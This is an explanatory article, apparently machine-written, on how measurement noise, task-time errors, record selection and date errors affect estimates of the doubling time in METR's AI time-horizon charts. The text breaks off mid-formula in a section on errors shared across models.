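# Exponential trends in AI capability under noisy measurement

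## What an exponential trend in AI capability is and how it is measured

AI capability follows an exponential trend when newer models raise a measured score by roughly the same factor in each equal period of time. To look for such a trend, researchers give models of different ages the same tests, plot each model's score against its release date and fit a line through the points. The best-known such chart comes from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). It plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every few months for years.

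Each point on such a chart is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks, timings from a few people who did those tasks, and results from models that may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. People still extend the fitted line to forecast what AI will be able to do years from now, so it matters how much error the line can have before the forecast becomes meaningless.

### Exponential growth, the log scale and the doubling time

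A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor each year (1, 2, 4, 8), while one that grows linearly gains the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some of METR's figures in round numbers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. An ordinary vertical axis makes the early gains in an exponential trend hard to see. If the axis is tall enough for 12 hours, GPT-4 sits at one 180th of the height and is hard to tell from zero, although it could handle tasks eight times as long as GPT-3.5 could.

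A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height. The step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one day to two, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. The usual way to fit that line is a linear regression on the logarithm of the score:

log₂(score) = a + b × date

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. With dates in years and logarithms to base 2, the measured quantity doubles *b* times per year, so its doubling time is 1/*b* years. If *b* is 2, the quantity doubles every six months and quadruples every year. Using a different logarithm base would change the units of *b* but not the doubling time.

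Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is how far a point lies above or below the fitted line, measured here in doublings. A model that scores twice what the line predicts for its date has a residual of +1, and one that scores half the prediction has a residual of −1.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

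Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. That share cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, and models now saturate individual benchmarks quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure without such a ceiling. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. The 80% horizon is defined the same way, with 80% probability. One reason to measure task length is that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps, according to METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

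The measurement starts from a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that the models attempt. METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a Python script that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster.

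To measure how long these tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The human task time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on the log scale, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without human attempts, METR's researchers estimated the time. Like the models, the people started each task without prior context. On its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that someone who already knows the project would be faster.

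Next, each model attempts the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its successive steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task; METR has since used six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run succeeds when it meets a threshold set at human performance.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of human task time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. To turn that pattern into one number per model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

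P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula, *t* is the human task time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the *h* and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family dominates the result. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

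OpenAI's o3, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the paper. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If we take the ratio to be five, β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and the curve predicts that o3 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 22 minutes, 50% on tasks that take 110 minutes and 20% on tasks that take a little over nine hours. The predicted success rate falls gradually over a wide range of task lengths, and the 50% threshold is a convention.

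The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

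A model's time horizon also depends on the task suite used to measure it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 having a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure comes from the TH1 suite. On TH1.1, the larger suite that followed, METR (2026) put the same model at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 frontier models by release date and ran the regression described above on the logarithms of those horizons. A frontier model here is one that was the best measured, or close to it, when it was released.

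### A second series built without human timings

The other main series is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, without needing to time people on tasks. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together from the answers. If only strong models do well on a benchmark, the method rates that benchmark as hard, and a model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high ability score.

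METR's logistic curve is closely related to these methods. Kwa and colleagues point out that they fix each task's difficulty in advance from human times, whereas item response theory estimates it from the test takers' results. METR's scale therefore has a unit that anyone can understand, but errors in the human times carry over to it. The ECI avoids those errors, but its points have no meaning outside the index.

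The ECI also has no doubling time in the ordinary sense, because its zero is arbitrary and a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80. Its trend can still be compared with METR's. The logarithm of the horizon has the same role in METR's formula as ability has in item response theory, so a steady yearly gain in ECI points corresponds to a straight line on METR's log scale. This does not show that equal steps on either scale are equally large gains in ability, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that on METR's scale they are not.

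### METR's results in 2025 and 2026

METR's first result, published in March 2025, was that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The revised paper, which includes o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is about 1.8 doublings per year, or growth by a factor of 3.4 per year.

The doubling time is easy to check from the first and last models in the series. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. The regression gives a somewhat longer doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months) because it also uses the models in between, and o3 lies well above the fitted line.

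The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the task families at random, with repeats allowed, then the tasks within those families and the runs within those tasks, and refits everything. The spread of the doubling times from 10,000 such refits gives the interval. It reflects the uncertainty from testing these particular tasks and runs, but not errors in the human task times, which each refit treats as exact.

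In January 2026 METR moved to TH1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, with the scores of the oldest models carried over from TH1. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days) across the tasks of TH1.1 and a newer suite, TH2. This amounts to tenfold growth per year.

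Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time is 207 days or 110. Kwa and colleagues asked when models would reach a horizon of one month of human work, which they set at 167 hours. Getting there from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings, or about 3.7 years at 207 days each and a little under two years at 110 days each. But the two doubling times come from different models and different tasks, so the gap between them does not by itself prove that progress sped up. A doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing the models, tasks and range of dates used to estimate it.

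### Four questions about one line

Four questions about a chart of this kind are easy to confuse: whether there is any growth, how fast it is, whether it is exponential, and whether its pace has changed.

Capability is growing if the slope *b* is above zero, and METR's data are strong evidence that it is. Measurement error could produce a 3,300-fold rise without any real growth only if it were enormous and consistently favoured the newer models. The speed of growth is less certain because it depends on the exact value of *b*, and a modest error can turn a seven-month doubling time into a six-month one.

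A regression will fit a straight line to any set of points, even points that lie on a curve, so a positive or precisely estimated slope does not show that growth is exponential. The residuals provide evidence about the shape. If the oldest and newest models tend to sit above the line and the middle ones below it, growth is faster than exponential; the reverse pattern suggests that growth is slowing down.

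A change of pace means a breakpoint, a date when the slope of the trend changes, with straight lines on the log scale before and after it. With few models, a breakpoint can look much like a smooth upward bend. The two lead to different forecasts because the doubling time stays constant after a breakpoint but keeps getting shorter along an upward bend. Whether the trend appears to have sped up may also depend on what the test covers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

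### Random error, level error and slope error

How much harm a measurement error does depends less on its size than on its pattern across the models. A simple way to see this is to split the error in each score into parts:

log₂(measured score) = log₂(true score) + L + S × date + e

The term *e* is random error, which differs from model to model without any pattern and scatters the points around the line. Much of it averages out with more models, tasks and runs.

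*L* is a level error, which multiplies all scores by the same factor and so moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Suppose that METR's hired professionals were slow, and that every task really takes half as long as recorded. Every horizon would then be twice as long as it should be, and every point one doubling too high, but the slope and the doubling time would be right. A level error by a factor of *k* does shift the date at which the line reaches a given height, by log₂(*k*) doubling times. Kwa and colleagues remark that their broad forecast holds even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10. They are right, because a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which at 207 days each shifts the date by just under two years.

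The term *S* × date is a slope error, which tilts the line because it changes with the model's date or the length of the tasks. The regression estimates the slope as *b* + *S* instead of the true *b*, and adding more models doesn't remove the difference. If something inflates scores by only an additional 19% each year, which is a quarter of a doubling, a true doubling time of 207 days is measured as 181 days.

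Uncertainty about the trend can be fairly narrow even when uncertainty about single models is wide, as with METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises the horizons of all models together. That part of the uncertainty is a level error, which leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any particular model.

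This argument does not hold when a mistake is confined to one end of the suite, because short tasks determine the horizons of old models and long tasks determine those of new ones. This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs whose task times are annotators' estimates. The estimates were too low, particularly for the easiest tasks. That lowers the horizons of the weaker models and makes the growth look steeper, which may partly explain why the measured doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

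In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR, is that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, the newest models' horizons are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

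## How much noise it takes to hide or imitate a trend

An exponential trend tolerates a wrong level far better than a wrong slope. The fitted line reaches a target score *H* on the date

date = (log₂ H − a) / b

A level error of factor *k* changes only *a*, so it moves the forecast date by log₂(*k*) doubling times. The real date is later than the forecast if the scores are too high, and earlier if they are too low.

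| All scores wrong by a factor of | Doublings | Shift at a 7-month doubling time | Shift at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |

The tenfold error that METR considered in March 2025 moves the projected date by one year instead of two at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. The shift is this small because growth is fast. For a quantity that doubles every five years, the same error would move the date by almost 17 years.

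Errors of these sizes do occur. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote in a METR note of January 2026 that different conventions for timing people could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, equivalent to a month or two of progress. He also reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical program, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If models improve equally fast at both, computer use trails software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 19 to 24 months at the faster pace.

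An error in the doubling time shifts a forecast more than an error in the horizon does, and the shift grows with the distance to the target. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they assume. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Over eight doublings, an error of one eighth in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a twofold error in every measured horizon.

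The forecast depends mostly on the slope. When METR published its first result, it was fairly confident only that the pace was between one and four doublings per year. Eight doublings would take eight years at the slowest pace in that range and two years at the fastest.

Level errors are also tolerable only when forecasting dates. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That difference of 0.9 doublings hardly matters to a forecast for 2030, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model can do now.

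### How precisely scattered points fix a slope

Least squares computes the slope as

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where *xᵢ* is the release date of model *i*, *x̄* is the average date and *yᵢ* is the base-2 logarithm of the score. If one score is too high by one doubling, the slope changes by (*xᵢ* − *x̄*) / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)². A model released near the average date therefore has almost no influence on the slope, however wrong its score is, while the oldest and newest models have the most.

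Now suppose that every score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, measured in doublings. Independent errors add up through their squares, so the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)². With *n* models whose dates have a standard deviation of *s*, that last sum equals *n* × *s*². The standard error of the slope, its typical random error, is therefore

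SE(b) = σ / (√n × s)

Noise in the scores raises the standard error of the trend's estimated slope, and more models or a wider spread of dates reduce it. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of models. To halve it, METR would need four times as many models from the same period, or the same number of models spread over twice the period. A longer period usually contains more models as well. If developers release models at a steady rate, doubling the length of the record reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.8.

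Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem while developing the method. Their exploratory series began with GPT-4 and used only tasks of a minute or longer. It gave a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars, because the dates covered two years and the horizons only five doublings. With the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. They concluded that such data could not support a forecast, and wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well.

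The scores of those old models are crude, but their early dates still make them useful for estimating the slope. Kwa remarks that the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. A quick calculation supports this. If GPT-2 and o3 alone determined the slope, the doubling time would be 5.4 months with the shorter value and 6.7 months with the longer one. Including the models released between those two reduces the difference further.

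The √*n* in the formula assumes that the errors are independent, but an error that affects only the newest models does not shrink as more of them are added to the chart.

### Six models and one bad score

The table below lists six models from the TH1.1 results that METR published in January 2026. Each model scored higher than the one before it. Months are counted from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. The last column shows how far each model lies from the line fitted through all six.

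| Model | Released | Month | Horizon in minutes (95% range) | Residual in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 7.8 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −0.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 23.4 | 60 (32–106) | −0.37 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 25.1 | 121 (74–201) | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 28.8 | 214 (117–480) | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 32.4 | 320 (170–729) | +0.05 |

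The slope is 0.222 doublings per month, a doubling time of 4.5 months. The residuals imply noise of 0.66 doublings, so a typical score misses the line by a factor of about 1.6. The six dates have a standard deviation of 11.7 months, so the standard error of the slope is 0.66 / (√6 × 11.7), or 0.023 doublings per month. With only six points, the 95% range extends 2.8 standard errors to either side, which gives doubling times from 3.5 to 6.3 months. METR's estimate for models released since 2023, from a somewhat different selection, is 131 days (4.3 months), with a range of 107 to 161 days.

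If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were 160 minutes, slightly below the bottom of METR's range for it, instead of 320, the doubling time would rise from 4.5 months to 4.8. Halving the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is near the middle of the series, would raise it only to 4.6 months. The first model in the series, GPT-4 0314, has the most influence. Halving its horizon would reduce the doubling time to 4.1 months.

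METR's change of task suite was a real test of this kind. On the older suite, TH1, the two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. Restoring those two figures and keeping the other four gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Revising the scores of these two 2023 models therefore moved the trend more than halving the newest model's score would.

Errors that affect several models of the same age also distort the trend more than a single bad score does. If all four 2025 horizons were half as long, the doubling time would rise from 4.5 months to 5.4. METR found a milder error of this kind after it published the table. The program that fitted the success curves included a penalty that made them slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that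 the March correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If all four 2025 horizons fell by 20% and the two GPT-4 horizons stayed the same, the doubling time would rise to 4.8 months.

### How much noise would hide the growth

For the four 2025 models alone, halving the last score raises the doubling time from 4.0 months to 6.7. This is a 69% change, whereas the same error changed the longer trend's doubling time by 8%.

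| | Six models, 2023–2025 | Four models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first to last release | 32 months | 9 months |
| Standard deviation of the dates | 11.7 months | 3.5 months |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 95% range | 3.5–6.3 months | 2.2–22 months |
| Doubling time with the last score halved | 4.8 months | 6.7 months |
| Noise per score that would hide the growth | a factor of 22 | a factor of 1.7 |

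The last row shows how large the random errors would have to be, with the slope unchanged, for the slope's 95% range to include zero. It gives the errors as 95% ranges in either direction. To hide the growth across all six models, the 95% range of METR's estimates for a model with a true horizon of one hour would have to run from three minutes to 22 hours. Noise that large would also be visible, because six points would fall as close to a line as these do only about 1% of the time.

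For the four 2025 models, errors of a factor of 1.7 would be enough to hide the trend, and METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The four scores happen to lie close to a line, so the 95% range for their growth rate still excludes zero, but it includes everything from a near standstill to rapid acceleration.

This explains how people can disagree about whether the same chart contains any information. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat* accepts that a trend is visible over several years but objects that it vanishes in shorter windows. It argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, was obviously better, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially.

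The complaint is largely fair, although requiring that the ranges not overlap is too strict a test. If two models' scores have independent 95% ranges of a factor of two in either direction, the ranges overlap until the scores are two doublings apart. But a gap of 1.4 doublings, a factor of 2.7, is already larger than chance would normally produce between equal models. The trend takes ten months to produce that gap if the doubling time is seven months, and five months if it is 3.6 months. Shared errors cancel when two models are compared, which helps a little. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

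Despite the noise, the scores in the six-model example narrow the doubling time to a range of less than a factor of two. A more radical critic, in a discussion published by Transformer, holds that the uncertainty is so great that the chart should not change anyone's views, except those of people who doubt that AI is improving at software engineering at all. That is wrong for the series as a whole, though it is nearly right for a single new score or a few months of scores.

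### Records set by models that never improve

Noise can also make capability appear to grow when it isn't growing. Charts of frontier models are especially prone to this because they show records, and a record can only go up. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the running maximum of METR's horizons across 26 models. The line stays flat when a later model scores lower, but it rises and stays up when noise pushes a model's score above the previous record.

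Measurement error alone can make a chart of record results seem to show that capability has doubled. If 30 models have exactly equal ability, and each is measured with a random error whose 95% range is a factor of two in either direction, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the final record, which is the highest of the 30 measurements, would on average exceed the models' true ability by 1.04 doublings.

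METR measured about 11.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, but the gap between the unluckiest and luckiest of the 30 identical models would average only about 2.1 doublings. For the luckiest to measure 11.7 doublings above their shared true ability, the typical error would have to be a factor of about 50.

Luck alone would also produce a record that flattens on a log scale, whereas METR's points have kept climbing at a steady or increasing rate. Among equally capable models, the record rises by an average of 0.78 doublings over the first ten models and by only another 0.26 over the next twenty, because each new record is harder to beat.

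Even when growth is real, selection makes the score of the model at the top of a chart too high on average, because the model is there partly because it is good and partly because its measurement error was favourable. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Claude Opus 4.6 is a likely example. The line through the six models above predicts a horizon of 7.5 hours for a model released in February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the true abilities of models vary around the line about as much as the measurement errors do, the best guess for its true horizon is halfway between the two on the log scale, at about 9.5 hours.

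If every record were inflated by the same amount, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be right. The slope becomes too steep if competition increases over time, because the inflation then grows. GPT-2 had no close rivals in METR's data, whereas a recent record-holder may be the luckiest of several similar models. Suppose the inflation grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 to 0.59 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5, the amount expected for the best of five equal models. The true doubling time in the six-model example would then be 4.9 months instead of 4.5. Wider error bars on the newest models would increase the effect, as would other biases that grow with time.

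METR also chooses which models to test. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier, but METR writes that it has limited capacity, tends to prioritize evaluations that inform risk assessments, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Its log includes models not expected to set records, such as OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A winner's curse comes from choosing which results to plot after the scores are in. Choosing models before testing them does not cause one in METR's scores, because the random errors arise only during the test.

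The same post makes a bolder claim, that the log-linear trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve used to compute the horizons, because any model that solves one more task will continue the trend. The curve can turn one extra success on a long task into a large jump in the horizon. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out in their statistical study of METR's chart, the curve is fitted without using release dates, so the growth over time is an empirical result. If developers had taken twice as long between releases, the same scores would have given a doubling time twice as long.

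### Why shuffling the record-setters proves nothing

A permutation test seems like an obvious way to check whether a trend could be luck. It assumes that release dates have nothing to do with ability, so any assignment of dates to scores is as likely as any other. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the dates and refits the line, then counts how often the shuffled slope is at least as steep as the real one.

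The six models above can be arranged in 720 orders. Their real order runs from the lowest score to the highest, which gives a steeper slope than any other order. The test therefore returns a probability of 1 in 720, or 0.14%, and the trend looks highly significant.

This result is not evidence of progress. Each record-setter by definition scores higher than all earlier ones, so a list of record-setters is always in ascending order, whether the scores come from real progress or chance. The test result therefore depends only on the length of the list. It is 1 in 24 with four records and 1 in 120 with five.

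The 30 identical models have no real trend, but they produce an average of four records, counting the first model. In 60% of cases they produce four or more, which is enough for the test to show a statistically significant trend at the usual 5% level. In about 35% of cases they produce five or more, which is enough at the 1% level.

A valid test has to shuffle all the measured models, including those that didn't set a record. METR's comparison of its two suites gives TH1 scores for twelve models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Three of them, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below an earlier model. Among the 66 pairs of models, the newer one scored lower in only three, and one other pair was released on the same day. Fewer than one in 300,000 random orders match the release dates that well. This figure is only an illustration, because the list leaves out some models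 METR tested, including some that were far behind the frontier. But it doesn't rely on counting only record-setting models, which would force the scores to rise.

The number of record scores also shows that the trend isn't just noise. If 33 models were equally able, luck would produce about four records. METR had TH1 scores for 33 models and counted 17 of them as state of the art. Even if METR applied that label generously, the excess is far too large to be chance. METR's interest in promising models can't explain it either, because that selection would make no difference if all models were equally able.

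### Errors in the dates

So far we have assumed that the dates are exact. Random errors in the scores make the slope less certain but don't bias it, whereas random errors in the dates make it too shallow on average.

The reason is that date errors stretch the horizontal axis. Some of the models that appear oldest are really a bit newer than their recorded dates, and some of those that appear newest are really a bit older. The recorded dates therefore cover a wider range than the true ones, while the scores cover the same range as before. If the true dates have a standard deviation of *s* and the date errors have a standard deviation of *u*, the slope shrinks on average by the factor

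s² / (s² + u²)

and the doubling time grows by the inverse. This is called attenuation. Unlike the uncertainty in the slope, it does not go away with more models.

A long record also reduces attenuation. With date errors of two months, the doubling time would appear about 3% too long across all six models, but about 33% too long across the four 2025 models. At 33%, a doubling time of four months would appear to be more than five.

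Kwa and colleagues date a model by its first public announcement. That day is usually known exactly, but it may not be the right date to use, because a laboratory may finish training a model long before announcing it. A constant delay shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but a delay that varies at random from one model to the next flattens the slope. Analysts can also introduce date errors through carelessness, for instance by using the day METR posted a score instead of the day the model came out. METR posted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score 39 days after its release and Claude Opus 4.5's after 25 days, but o3's on the same day. Using the posting dates for the four 2025 models changes their doubling time only from 4.0 to 4.1 months.

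Some of the earliest points in METR's series come from substitute models. The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, those points are too high for their dates, and the true trend is steeper than the fitted one.

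The tight fit limits how much attenuation can have occurred. If all the scatter around the line came from random errors in the dates, the right method would be to regress the dates on the scores instead of the scores on the dates. For the six models, this gives a doubling time of 4.3 months instead of 4.5. The ratio of the two is *R*², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for, which is 0.96 here. Kwa and colleagues also report an *R*² of at least 0.96 for their longer series, so random date errors could have lengthened its 207-day doubling time by no more than about eight days.

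## How uncertain each model's score is

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The range indicates how much the result could have differed if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. Like the interval for the trend, it leaves out errors in the human task times, and it also assumes that METR fitted the right type of curve.

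Four things can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. The model may fail a task that it would complete on a second try. The suite may happen to contain tasks that suit the model. A model also tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, so the suite's 228 tasks provide less information than 228 unrelated tasks would. Finally, a different curve fitted to the same results can cross 50% at a different task length.

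Chance variation between runs is smaller than METR's error bars. When METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same TH1 tasks with both. Claude Opus 4.5's score went from 289 minutes to 270, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 59, o3's from 94 to 78, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. The largest change is a factor of 1.5, and some of that comes from the new software. METR's error bars for these models are about a factor of two in each direction, though the upper bound for Opus 4.5 is more than four times its score. The error bars are wider than the changes between runs because they also account for the choice of tasks.

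### Why six runs of a task are not six tests

If a model had exactly a 50% chance on a task, six independent runs would all have the same result only once in 32 cases. In METR's data, agreement is the rule. Nguyen and Fithian examined the TH1.1 results of 26 AIs and found that 83% of the run sets were unanimous, where a run set is all the runs of one AI on one task. If the runs were independent and the fitted curves gave the right probability for every task, about 60% would be. (Even that figure is high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model.)

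The extra agreement can arise even if no run influences another. The fitted curve gives every two-hour task the same probability of success, but one may be trivial for a given model and another impossible. A success on the first run is therefore evidence that the task is easy for that model, so the other five runs will probably succeed too.

Anyone who counts these runs as separate tests will make the error bar too narrow. For *k* tasks with *n* runs each, an average success rate of *p*, and a correlation ρ between two runs of the same task, the standard error of the success rate is

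SE = √( p(1 − p) / (k n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

As an example, GPT-5 might attempt 30 tasks of about its horizon length six times each. It might always solve ten of them, never solve another ten, and have an even chance on each run of the rest, which is close to the pattern METR reports. In that case, *p* is one half and ρ is two thirds. Treating the 180 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.8.

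On a curve with a β of 0.86, where the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the success rate near the midpoint falls by about 15 points per doubling of task length. An error of 7.8 points therefore moves the 50% horizon by about half a doubling, which makes the 95% range a factor of two in each direction. Assuming independence would have given a factor of 1.4. This calculation is rough, because a real fit also uses much shorter and much longer tasks, but its result is close to METR's usual error bars.

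In this example, six runs of the same task give only about as much information as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. Increasing from six runs per task to unlimited runs would raise that figure to 1.5 and narrow the error bar by 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that wrongly assuming independence does not necessarily misplace the curve itself. Their model allows runs of the same task to be correlated, so it gives less weight to tasks with many runs because those runs are largely redundant.

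### How the hierarchical bootstrap works

METR's hierarchical bootstrap avoids the mistake by redrawing the tasks as well as the runs. As Alexander Barry of METR describes it, the TH1.1 suite has about 80 task families with between one and 20 tasks each. Nguyen and Fithian count 79. For one model, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79, with repeats allowed. Some families come up twice or more, and on average 37% do not come up at all.
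2. Within each of those families, redraw the tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, redraw the model's runs.
4. Recalculate the weights of the tasks, refit the success curve and record the horizon.

After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the error bar.

The order matters because tasks in a family resemble each other. A model that can solve one version of a puzzle can usually solve another. If the procedure began by redrawing single tasks, it would treat a family of 20 similar puzzles as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Redrawing whole families first makes the horizon vary more from one redraw to the next, which widens the error bar.

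In its fit, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 20 tasks therefore has about 4.5 times the total weight of a family with one task, instead of the 20 times it would have if all tasks were weighted equally. Barry found that removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

A bootstrap can only resample tasks that METR has already written. None of the tasks in TH1.1 takes people more than about 30 hours, so no resample contains a 60-hour task. If the suite as a whole differs from the work someone has in mind, every resample differs in the same way.

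### Errors that models share

All models attempt the same tasks, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy or hard shifts all their scores together. Nguyen and Fithian account for this in their statistical model by giving each task a single difficulty that applies to all AIs. That difficulty combines a part predicted from the human task time, a deviation shared by the task's family, and a deviation specific to the task.

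Shared errors make comparisons more precise than the separate error bars suggest. If the errors of two models each have a standard deviation of σ doublings and a correlation of *r*, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of

σ × √( 2(1 − r) )

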